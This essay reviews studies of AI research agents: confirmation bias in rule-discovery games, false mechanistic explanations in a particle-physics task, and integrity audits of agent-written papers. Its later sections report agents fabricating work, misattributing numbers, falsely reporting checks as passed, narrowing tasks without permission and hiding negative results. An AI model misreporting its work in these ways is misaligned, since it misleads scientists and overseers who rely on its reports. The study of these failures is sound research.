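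The ratio may not explain much of the success. Turning on reasoning helped Qwen3 at all three sizes but also lowered the ratio. The 32-billion-parameter version went from solving 33% of games to 41%, while its ratio dropped from 0.50 to 0.14. Some of the rules are also narrower than a model's likely first guess. Given −11, −31, −41, a model might guess "decreasing" when the true rule is "all numbers end in 1". The triple 50, 40, 30 fits that guess and refutes it by getting a "no", but the ratio counts it as a sign of confirmation bias.

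The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. With "Think-in-Opposites", the model has to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. With "Dual-Goal", triples that fit the rule are called DAX and all others MED, and the model has to find both rules. A similar relabelling had greatly improved people's success in 1980. Klayman and Ha point out that these people ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they ran positive tests of both rules, and a positive test of the MED rule is also a negative test of the DAX rule.

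Jhaveri and colleagues report that the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but those averages match only the six configurations that reason before answering. The other five averaged 19% without instructions, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. The success rate of one of these, Qwen3 32B without reasoning, fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal.

### Games where the first guess is too narrow

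Games in which negative tests are clearly the better choice give a fairer test of whether models should run more of them. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) builds such games from word categories. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", and the three starting examples come from a narrower one such as "vertebrate" (for instance, a bat, a seabird and a tarsier). A player who guesses "vertebrate" and tries only more vertebrates will be told that each one fits. The player has to try an animal that isn't a vertebrate, such as an insect, to find out that the guess is too narrow.

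In June 2026, the researchers reported results for 12 models, each playing 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of its games, GPT-OSS-120B 68% and GLM-5 58%. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 41%, the most of any model that doesn't reason before answering. That group also included Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small. The small models did poorly even with reasoning, with Qwen3.5-9B solving 21% and GPT-5-Nano 12%. The other models were GPT-5-Mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5.

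The models that don't reason before answering used positive tests 66% to 82% of the time. The figure was 39% for GPT-5-Mini, 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24% for GPT-OSS-20B, so most of these models' tests were attempts to disprove their own guesses, though they weren't told to do this. Not all language models, then, favor tests that would confirm their guesses, at least in this kind of game.

Models that ran more positive tests solved fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The same pattern appeared within models. GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests 20% of the time in games it solved and 50% of the time in games it failed. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a difficult category could both change how a model tests and make it fail.

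FalsifyBench doesn't show whether models adapt their tests to the kind of mistake in their guess. Every game is designed to make the first guess too narrow, and the relation between the guess and the true rule changes only as the model revises its guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini label this relation at every test, and the guess was too narrow in more than half of the tests for every model except GPT-5.2-Chat. Guesses partly overlapped with the true rule more often in failed games than in successful ones (by 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Chat), and a positive test can refute such a guess. Some of the extra positive tests in failed games may therefore have been sensible. To check whether models adapt, the researchers would need to compare the tests a model chose when its guess was too narrow with those it chose when its guess was too wide or overlapping, but they break down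 positive testing only by model, outcome and category.

The paper reports how often a test refuted the model's current guess, which is a closer measure of whether models look for evidence against their own hypotheses. The rate ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Poor guesses were a separate cause of failure. In 92% of the games it failed, GPT-5.2-Chat at some point proposed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels, rather than about the things the words stood for.

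### Whether the habit has to be trained

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that good scientists ask of every result, even one they hoped for, what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong. They say scientists develop this habit over years of working among other scientists. In their view, a model that answers the question when prompted is doing something different, and current agents don't reliably ask it unprompted. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that agents revised their beliefs in response to a refutation in only 26% of cases.

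One objection is that people also fail to look for evidence against their own hypotheses, as most of Wason's students did. Bisht and colleagues agree that individual scientists are biased, but argue that models should be compared with science as a whole, where reviewers and rival groups catch an individual's mistakes. But that comparison is about whether anyone checks an agent's work, rather than whether the agent looks for contrary evidence itself, and a laboratory can arrange for people to check a model's work.

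There is also little evidence that scientific training teaches people to look for evidence against their own hypotheses. Wason found no difference between students with arts and science backgrounds, but his sample was so small that he could easily have missed one. He distinguished being able to test a belief from being ready to, and thought readiness depended on more than intelligence. Neither of the language model studies tested working scientists on its games.

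There is better evidence that prompting models to look for counter-evidence is unreliable. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026), Xiao and Yu gave ten models a search tool and asked them questions about fictional people and events. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 42 percentage points, and its searches turned up opposing evidence much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points even though its searches found opposing evidence as often as before. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had no detectable loss. Xiao and Yu also told models to seek counter-evidence or read both sides. In some cases, the models opened more of the opposing documents but became less accurate.

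Training looks more promising. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 on the tests it had proposed when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction. Without the instruction, the trained model solved about as many number games as the original had with it. It also improved at a different game, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine, though giving it the instruction helped more.

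Training also made the 8-billion-parameter version better at correcting its own mathematics. With up to five retries after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025, a difficult school competition, up from 33% before training. The 32-billion-parameter version's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Bisht and colleagues may therefore be right that the habit has to be trained, but ordinary fine-tuning seems to teach at least some of it.

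### From rule games to laboratory questions

Rule games leave out much of what makes experiments difficult. The feedback is nearly always correct, tests take almost no effort, and it is easy to see what a guess predicts. For example, if the guess is "numbers that go up in twos", 2 4 7 clearly doesn't fit. In a laboratory, measurements are noisy, and working out what a hypothesis predicts can be most of the work.

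Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, used a simulation closer to laboratory biology. Each simulated organism has 20 genes with invented names and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent raises, lowers or blocks genes, observes three traits, and must then name the fault. The researchers ran 420 sessions with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1.

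Only 24% of the experiments that agents chose could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, compared with 19% of experiments chosen at random. This is consistent with the number games, in which models do little to seek tests that could prove them wrong. But better choices alone would not have solved the problem, because agents ran at least one distinguishing experiment in 91% of sessions and named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

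To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues showed models the record of a session along with two possible faults. When the researchers also supplied the predicted result of every experiment under each fault, the models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, they were right 51% to 74% of the time. A number game can't reveal this weakness, because its predictions are trivial to work out.

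Agents can also look for contrary evidence selectively. For *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents synthetic health records in which an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. The numbers were the same whether the exposure was alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination. After running the correct analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about one further command on average when the exposure was alcohol, and more than four when it was vaccination. Checking a surprising result more carefully is reasonable, but the model based its final answer on a flawed analysis that hid part of the harm in 66% of the vaccination runs, compared with 6% of the alcohol runs.

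Clearer instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. GLM-5.2 found harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccination runs, a gap of 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 54 points after Yang specified which effect to estimate and pointed out which variables came after the exposure.

GPT-5.6 Sol never settled on the flawed analysis under either label, but it lost 42 points in Xiao and Yu's experiment when a user suggested a wrong answer. If a model can do so well on one test of handling contrary evidence and so badly on another, its score in a rule game is weak evidence of how it will behave in a laboratory.

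## Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

An agent can misinterpret the results of an experiment in several ways. Suppose a gardener gives a new fertiliser to four tomato plants, and a week later they are taller than four untreated plants. If the gardener concludes that the fertiliser works on all vegetables, they are generalising beyond the conditions they tested. If they conclude that it works on tomatoes, they are treating a preliminary result as conclusive, since four plants can be taller by luck. If they say it works by adding nitrogen, but their soil tests show no change in nitrogen, their explanation contradicts their own data.

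Further experiments can correct a hasty or overly broad conclusion, but the gardener can catch the false cause just by comparing the explanation with measurements already in the notebook. A false cause can also do harm later, because people use explanations to predict where a result will stop holding.

### Telling muons from electrons by their light

*Position* (Eulig, 2026) tests whether agents give false explanations, using a problem from particle physics. The agents could run a simulation in which a muon or an electron passes 10 to 25 metres from a light detector buried in ice. Both particles produce Cherenkov light, which charged particles give off when they move through ice faster than light does. The agents had to find out whether the two particles can be told apart by photon arrival times at a single detector.

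A muon travels in a straight line for 100 metres or more and emits light at a fixed angle, so only light from a short piece of its track reaches the detector directly. That light arrives in a sharp burst, followed by light that the ice scattered and light from electrons that the muon knocked loose. An electron quickly turns into a shower of particles a few metres across, and the shower's light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

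A good measure is therefore the fraction of photons that arrive within a short time W of the first one:

early fraction = photons arriving less than W after the first ÷ all photons in the event.

With W set to 1 nanosecond, the early fraction at 10 metres is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

At 10 metres, the spread (standard deviation) of the arrival times is almost the same for the two particles, although it ought to be larger for muons because their tracks are long. Muons do have the larger spread at 20 and 25 metres, but mainly because of the stragglers.

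The other tempting measure is the fraction of an event's photons that arrive in the first quarter of its time span. At 10 metres, an electron event typically has 114 photons and a muon event 14. With so many photons, an electron event usually has a few that arrive very late and stretch the time span. If 113 photons arrive within 15 nanoseconds and the last one arrives after 80, the first quarter is 20 nanoseconds long and contains all but one. Electrons therefore score higher than muons at 10 metres (0.92 against 0.69), although their light has no sharp burst. At 25 metres, where both particles leave about four photons, the scores are equal.

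### Four prompts

In the study, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem 20 times, five times with each of four prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each tried every prompt once. Eulig calls each run an episode.

Eulig labelled an episode "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if it met two conditions. First, repeating the agent's method on the data it had presented as evidence had to reproduce its result. Second, the agent had to give an explanation that contradicted the agent's own data, or claim that its explanation held generally after testing at only one or two distances. An episode in which the agent gave no explanation could not receive the label.

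| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Research question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five required steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| False belief that electrons produce more early light | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total with a correct answer and a wrong mechanism | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

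None of the five Claude agents given only the research question found a timing measure that worked across the range of distances. All five agents given the formula used it well, choosing a window of 0.5 to 1 nanosecond and warning that the measure became unreliable at 25 metres.

Three of the open-ended agents counted photons in the first fifth or quarter of the event's time span and saw that electrons scored higher at 10 metres. All three explained this by saying that the compact shower produces a sharper early burst, but in their own data the muons had the sharper burst.

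The five required steps seem to have stopped Claude from giving wrong explanations, but four of those five agents ended up with measures they didn't explain. Three counted photons and one used a statistical classifier. All four had computed the early fraction, but with windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds, too wide to pick out the burst.

### Episode 19

All five Claude agents with the planted belief found it was false. The agent in episode 19 said so too, then chose the spread of arrival times as the best measure. It explained that light from many points along the muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the muon spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons.

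The agent also rejected the early fraction, saying that the direction of the difference was not stable. But its own table showed a higher early fraction for muons at every distance: 0.365 versus 0.170 at 10 metres, 0.365 versus 0.200 at 20 metres, and 0.363 versus 0.338 at 25 metres.

Eulig concludes that an agent can be honest about one claim and still fail to check the next. The prompt may also have contributed to the mistake, because it also included the claim that muons should have the larger spread, since their light comes from a range of distances. The explanation in episode 19 is a more detailed version of that claim. The agent rejected one idea from the prompt but built on this one, which resembles the deference to users that Xiao and Yu measured.

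### Testing the explanation under other conditions

Eulig proposes that a reviewer work out what the agent's explanation predicts under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then compare the prediction with data from those conditions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that electron events have the larger spread at every distance. This was true at 10 metres (5.68 nanoseconds against 4.73), but muon events had the larger spread at 20 metres (10.25 against 9.10) and at 25 metres (8.84 against 6.61). The agent already had these numbers, so the check needed no new simulation.

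This check flagged four of the seven wrong explanations. It couldn't flag the other three because the open-ended agents that gave them had noticed that their measure faded with distance and had limited their claims accordingly. For these, Eulig computed the 1-nanosecond early fraction from the same data as a companion check. The fraction was higher for muons, which contradicts the claim that electrons have the sharper burst. The companion check only works if somebody already knows a good measure, so it suits replications and benchmarks better than new discoveries.

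Together the checks caught all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after labelling the episodes. The rate at which they would reject sound explanations is unknown, but the study's data suggest it could be high. At 25 metres, the early fraction failed to put muons ahead in 11 of 26 single runs, so a check at that distance would often have rejected the correct explanation. One of the four flagged cases rests on a reversal at 25 metres that disappeared when Eulig pooled several runs.

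The check can also miss errors if it tests only the direction of a difference. At 10 metres, episode 19's explanation would have passed such a test, because 6.73 is larger than 6.52, even though the spread it predicted is far too large. To be useful, the check needs enough data under the new conditions and should compare sizes as well as directions. Even then, an explanation that passes could still be wrong.

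### How much 28 episodes can show

Eulig claims only that this kind of failure exists. The study supports that claim but provides little evidence about how common the failure is. Even if all 20 Claude episodes had used the same prompt, 4 of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. All the episodes used one simulation, and the Gemini models also ran in a different scaffold from Claude.

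Eulig wrote the labelling rule and applied it alone, although the simulation data are public and others can recheck the labels. The three open-ended cases are debatable. Those agents said that electrons concentrate their photons in the leading edge, which is true under their own definition of "early". The contradicting numbers come from Eulig's later calculation, which the agents never saw. Episode 19 is much clearer, because the contradiction is in the agent's own tables. A stricter reader might count only one case in 20 for Claude.

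The early fraction, the good measure, also has limits. At 25 metres, with about 500 events per particle, it was 0.428 for muons and 0.418 for electrons, a difference that could easily be chance. Eulig attributes this to the small number of photons, and the spread's failure at 10 metres to a physical cause. That distinction is sound, but at 25 metres the spread separated the particles better than the early fraction did.

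### Questions that combine several experiments

Evidence also comes from newer models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions come with figures such as spectra, gels and microscope images, and many require combining several of them. The benchmark appeared in August 2026, and the researchers later added models released that autumn.

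Gemini 4 Argon scored highest with 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 53.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 30.6%, but it refused to answer 500 questions, which counted as wrong. It answered 56% of the others correctly.

The error types that Han and colleagues describe include "overextrapolation", in which a model treats one result as conclusive when the answer depends on several, or invents experimental steps to fill a gap. Another is "inconsistency through reasoning", in which a model may draw a conclusion from one part of a figure that another part rules out. Two language models sorted 19,595 wrong answers by main cause, and experts reviewed the labels.

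The table combines these labels with the overall scores to estimate the share of all questions in which each error spoiled the answer. It leaves out errors with other causes, such as relying on familiar facts instead of the figure.

| Model | Correct | Misread a figure | Inconsistent reasoning | Overextrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 55% | 8% | 14% | 11% |
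| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53% | 10% | 10% | 13% |

The newer models misread far fewer figures than the older ones but went beyond the evidence about as often. This pattern is less certain than the scores because the labels involve judgement. SEE also grades only the final answer, so it can't detect the failure Eulig was looking for.

More information did not help the best models much. Web search raised Gemini 4 Argon's score to only 56.1%. With search and a code interpreter, GPT-6 Astra corrected 53 of its wrong answers but changed 52 correct answers to wrong ones.

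Han and colleagues also asked the same questions without the images. GPT-6.1 Sol declined to answer 48.5% of them because the image was missing, while Gemini 4 Argon did so for 0.8%. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy fell to 31.4%, so most of the answers it gave without the images were wrong. Guessing was not necessarily a fault, because the prompt asked for an answer.

### Results and interpretations in Kosmos reports

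SEE supplies the experimental results, whereas a research agent has to interpret results it produced itself. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, runs many agents for up to 12 hours to analyse a dataset and search the literature, then writes reports on its findings. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check 102 statements from three of these reports. The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate overall. The share was 85.5% for statements about data analysis, 82.1% for those from the literature, and 57.9% for interpretations that combined results.

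The percentages imply that there were only 19 interpretations and that 11 passed, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Experts tried to reproduce the data analyses, but judged interpretations only by whether they followed reasonably from the report. An interpretation that failed was therefore unsupported, but not necessarily false.

One failed interpretation concerned the brains of mice whose body temperature had dropped. A group of fats made up 31.0% of certain membrane lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that had the same brain cells activated but stayed warm. Kosmos described this as an adaptation to cold. But the figure for untreated control mice was 30.6%, so 0.6 points of the 1.0-point difference lay between two groups that had not been cooled. The expert doubted that such a small change meant anything. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends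 to make overly strong claims, and suspect that it confuses statistical significance with scientific value.

An outside audit, *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), found a similar mistake when it tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology. One was that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. The data covered only four cell lines, and the correlation was weak and negative. About 76% of randomly chosen sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong. The paper calls the hypothesis refuted, but "unsupported" would be fairer, since four cell lines are too few to refute it.

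Another hypothesis did much better. Kosmos proposed that the activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly breast cancer cells switch on a certain group of genes after radiation. Across 16 cell lines the correlation was 0.70, and only 0.4% of random genes matched it. The third hypothesis, that a set of 12 genes predicts the return of prostate cancer, had mixed support. Comparison with random genes separated the strong result from the weak one, and an agent could run that comparison before writing its report.

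Agents also overstate results they have only read about. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used a language model to judge whether the conclusions in research reports were stronger or broader than the cited sources supported. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna were materially overstated, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within a single system the number of documents cited made almost no difference.

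## Papers whose claims the record does not support

An agent that writes a paper leaves behind its code and output files, so a reader can compare the paper with what the agent did. Suppose the gardener with the tomato plants writes up the experiment. Reporting heights for plants that nobody measured would be fabrication. Reporting the height of the untreated plants as the height of the treated plants would be misattribution, because the number is real but was measured on other plants. Concluding from correct heights that the fertiliser works on all vegetables would, as before, be overinterpretation. Agents can also fabricate work, for example by describing a test they never ran.

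Software that copies numbers from the results files into the paper would prevent much misattribution, but stopping an agent from drawing too strong a conclusion from a correct number would require a different remedy.

### Follow-up papers for working scientists

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested agents on unpublished research. They asked ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, how they would continue their own papers. The scientists supplied 15 directions that an agent can pursue using only code, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a way of choosing measurements that reconstructs a function faster than two existing methods.

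These problems have no answer key, so each scientist said what a follow-up paper would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned the answers into task descriptions and checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The agent sees all the conditions in advance. It also gets internet access and the original paper with its code and data, and it has no time limit. If it stops early, the software restarts it up to five times to review and improve its work.

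Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, and Lee and colleagues published the results in October 2026. They graded each of the 135 papers on three conditions:

- Integrity means that the paper's claims match the code and logs.
- Completeness means that the agent delivered everything the task required, such as a plan written before the evaluation.
- Sufficiency means that the work clears the bar the scientist set.

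No paper met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity.

One failed checklist item fails the whole condition. Lee and colleagues also report how many papers passed at least 90% of the items. The table shows the number of papers, out of 15 for a single agent and 45 for a group of three.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
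|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 | 60–67% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | 54–65% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-analysed the grades and counted 2,376 integrity items, or about 18 per paper. A paper with 18 items can fail only one and still reach 90%. Forgiving that one item raises the number of Claude Opus 5.5's papers that pass from four to nine, so the strict count depends heavily on the grading rule. The rule matters much less for the six lowest-ranked agents, because they failed at least a third of the items, about six to eight in a typical paper.

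Under strict grading, only one paper, from GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it also passed the integrity check. But 128 papers lacked required files or records, and some of these gaps reflect bookkeeping more than science. The 83 papers that missed a target the scientist had set are better evidence of scientific problems. Lee and colleagues did not grade human-written papers in the same way, so it is unclear how many of those would pass every item.

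A paper could have more than one kind of integrity failure. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the records. Another category, fabrication, covered 68 papers that claimed work the agent had never done. Only 21 contained misleading comparisons or conclusions, the category closest to overinterpretation. Two presented results written directly into the code as if the agent had computed them.

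Many of the mismatches look small. One agent wrote that it trained a model for 400 rounds when the logs show 320, and another claimed ten repeat runs when it did nine. A reader still needs the correct number of runs to judge how far to trust an average.

### Habits behind the failures

Lee and colleagues examined the traces of 64 runs to find out how agents with so much time and information went wrong. Claude Opus 5 marked possible cases of three habits, and three of the researchers then checked its work.

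The most common habit, in 58 runs, was lenient self-checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check for missing experiments, but the program took its list from the launch script instead of the plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

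Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in a chemistry paper. It called a table of molecular features complete and later reported that every check had passed, but those checks were for problems such as typesetting errors and leftover placeholder text. More than 500 steps after first calling the table complete, the agent noticed that it listed only 17 of the 27 features.

In 34 runs, the agent backtracked too little. It noted that it had missed a requirement, or went ahead with a poor solution, instead of trying another approach. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its new method missed the target for learning from little data and did worse than the old method on all three extra materials. It had tried hard to improve the method, but then wrote the paper around these results. Reporting the shortfall was honest, so too little backtracking leads to inadequate papers more than to false ones.

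In 21 runs, the agent reduced the scope of the task without permission, by running fewer experiments, choosing an easier comparison or narrowing the goal. Researchers also reduce scope when a plan proves impractical, but this becomes fabrication if the paper still describes the original plan.

All six runs without lenient self-checking were by GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced only 12 of the 64 runs. This fits its better integrity score. The published list of audited runs includes none by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it is unknown how often those agents have the same habits.

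More time did not seem to help. An agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones. GPT-6 Astra typically finished in 1.3 hours and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 19.5.

### GPT-6 Astra as its own judge

GPT-6 Astra graded every paper, including its own, and ranked first. LLM judges tend to favour their own text, so the result needs some independent support.

Lee and colleagues gave scientists three anonymous follow-ups to their own papers, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgements on whether these papers had met the goal. Of the scientists' criticisms that the checklists covered, the judge shared 83% of those about major weaknesses and 64% of those about quality and impact. In another test, GPT-6 Astra graded 52 papers four times each and gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5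 did so for 57.7%.

These checks support the finding that the papers fell short of the scientists' goals, but they don't show whether the judge had favourites. The comparison with scientists included no papers by GPT-6 Astra, and the scientists judged the science rather than checking each claim against the logs. Even perfect consistency would not rule out bias in a judge.

In a better test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers with the same checklists. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30.

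| Developer of the agent | Items failed by GPT-6 Astra | Items failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra with all three groups. It was most lenient with Anthropic's agents, though the extra leniency could be chance. It still ranked OpenAI's agents first, so their lead is probably not due to favouritism by GPT-6 Astra. But another judge could have found a number of failures quite different from 114, and nobody has checked which judge is closer to human experts on integrity.

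Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program, which uses no language model, that tries to trace each number in a paper to its source. The program looks for the number in the agent's result files and compares the labels there with the words around the number in the paper. It certifies the number only if the match is good enough and better than the match for ten slightly altered values. People who had not seen the program's output judged that 78 of 85 certified numbers came from the right result.

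On average, the program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. This supports the judges' ranking without relying on any judge. However, the program processed only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers. It also certifies only about a third of correctly sourced numbers overall, so the sources in the two OpenAI agents' files must be unusually easy for it to find. Part of the gap may come from tidier files rather than more accurate papers.

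Claude Opus 5.5 was among the seven, at 14%, although GPT-6 Astra had rated its integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge checked only two or three points about numbers in each paper. Claude Opus 5.5 may report its main results correctly and be less careful with the rest.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the records could be invented, or it could belong to something else in the agent's files, and the judge's verdicts don't separate the two well. To see which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the right result, 47 appeared in the files only as something else, and 6 had no apparent source. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were in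 the files but belonged to something else.

A second person independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 94% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 before the first person revised four labels that did not follow the written rules.

Some of the mistakes are easy to recognise. One agent reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as that of its new method. Another reported the result of a single run as an average over three. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is the typical failure and that agents mainly need better record-keeping.

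The 81% is weaker evidence of misattribution than it seems. When the researchers changed the final digits of reported numbers, they still found 88% of the altered values somewhere in the same files. An invented number would usually turn up there too, and would be counted as misattributed. In one paper, an agent reported that its method multiplied the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57, and the matching entry in its files was a time of 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. The baseline score reported as the new method's is much better evidence.

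The labels also leave out whole numbers, so they can't detect an agent that claims ten repeat runs after doing nine. Nor do they cover claims in words about experiments that never happened. The study gives good evidence that agents often misplace real results, but fabricated work could still be common.

Published checks often group results that contradict the logs with results that have no source. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers, puts both in the same category. Audit systems such as ReAgent, from *Beyond the Text* (2026), compare papers with code and runs, and would be more useful to developers if they reported the two problems separately.

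### Objections that change nothing

Fabrication and overinterpretation also appear in a larger collection of runs from August 2026. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from published papers. In most of them, the agent was told what was already known and what remained puzzling, but not the answer. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task, and the models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

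Experts read traces and sorted the failures into 45 patterns, and a language-model judge then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs. It found about 16 per run. Fei and colleagues group them by cause:

- Poor grounding, where claims don't match the code, data or literature, accounted for 31% of the cases.
- Poor scientific integrity, such as taking shortcuts or hiding failures, accounted for 34%.
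- Shallow thinking, such as considering only one idea or not acting on criticism, accounted for 28%.
- Engineering problems, such as crashes, accounted for only 8%.

Fei and colleagues distinguish unsupported claims, invented evidence and overclaiming. In 72% of runs, the code did not carry out the method that the agent described. In 78%, the agent overclaimed and concealed negative results. Both rates were similar across systems, but the rate of invented results varied. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-Max. Some runs also reached a correct result for the wrong reason, as in Eulig's study.

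The most common pattern, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. In one run, an agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network explained less than 8% of the variation in demand, and the agent noted that such networks usually explain over 60%. In its self-review, the agent wrote that the network was "almost certainly broken" and that the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple forecast for comparison, but it did neither and still opened the abstract with the 22.4% difference in error.

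The agent overinterpreted the result of that comparison after explaining exactly why it shouldn't. Nothing in the comparison was fabricated or misattributed, the arithmetic was right, and the network did perform that badly.

The rates are less certain than such examples. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge agreed well with the experts (kappa 0.75), but Fei and colleagues don't report kappa for each pattern. They also say that their labels for shallow thinking, the group that includes the 82.5%, are less reliable.

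Fei and colleagues expect unsupported claims to persist in stronger models, because avoiding them requires only a comparison that current agents could already make. The October results count against this. The judge found mismatches between paper and code in all 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's papers, but in none of GPT-6 Astra's 15.

### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Even Claude Opus 4.8 has behaved much better in some settings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies in which it worked on the main questions of unpublished machine-learning papers. One paper was about controlling a language model's personality traits, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model has learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing time for experiments.

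The researchers read the agents' code and model calls and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the results look better. Both agents started with more attractive claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The agent studying personality traits ran a fair test of a rival method, and the result overturned the agent's headline claim. The agents delegated some work to other agents, which invented or misreported results five times. The supervising agent caught all five before the final draft, though it had explicit instructions to double-check that work.

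This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that the same model failed on integrity in all 15 of its papers, but the two studies used different standards. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception that made a result seem stronger, and an agent that writes 400 training rounds instead of 320 might not count. The instruction to double-check may also have helped. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two projects, so their results can show that an agent can give up a favourable claim, but not how often this happens.

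*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports similar evidence from a much larger project, in which hundreds of agents shared a preprint server for twelve weeks. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, which makes misattribution easier to catch.

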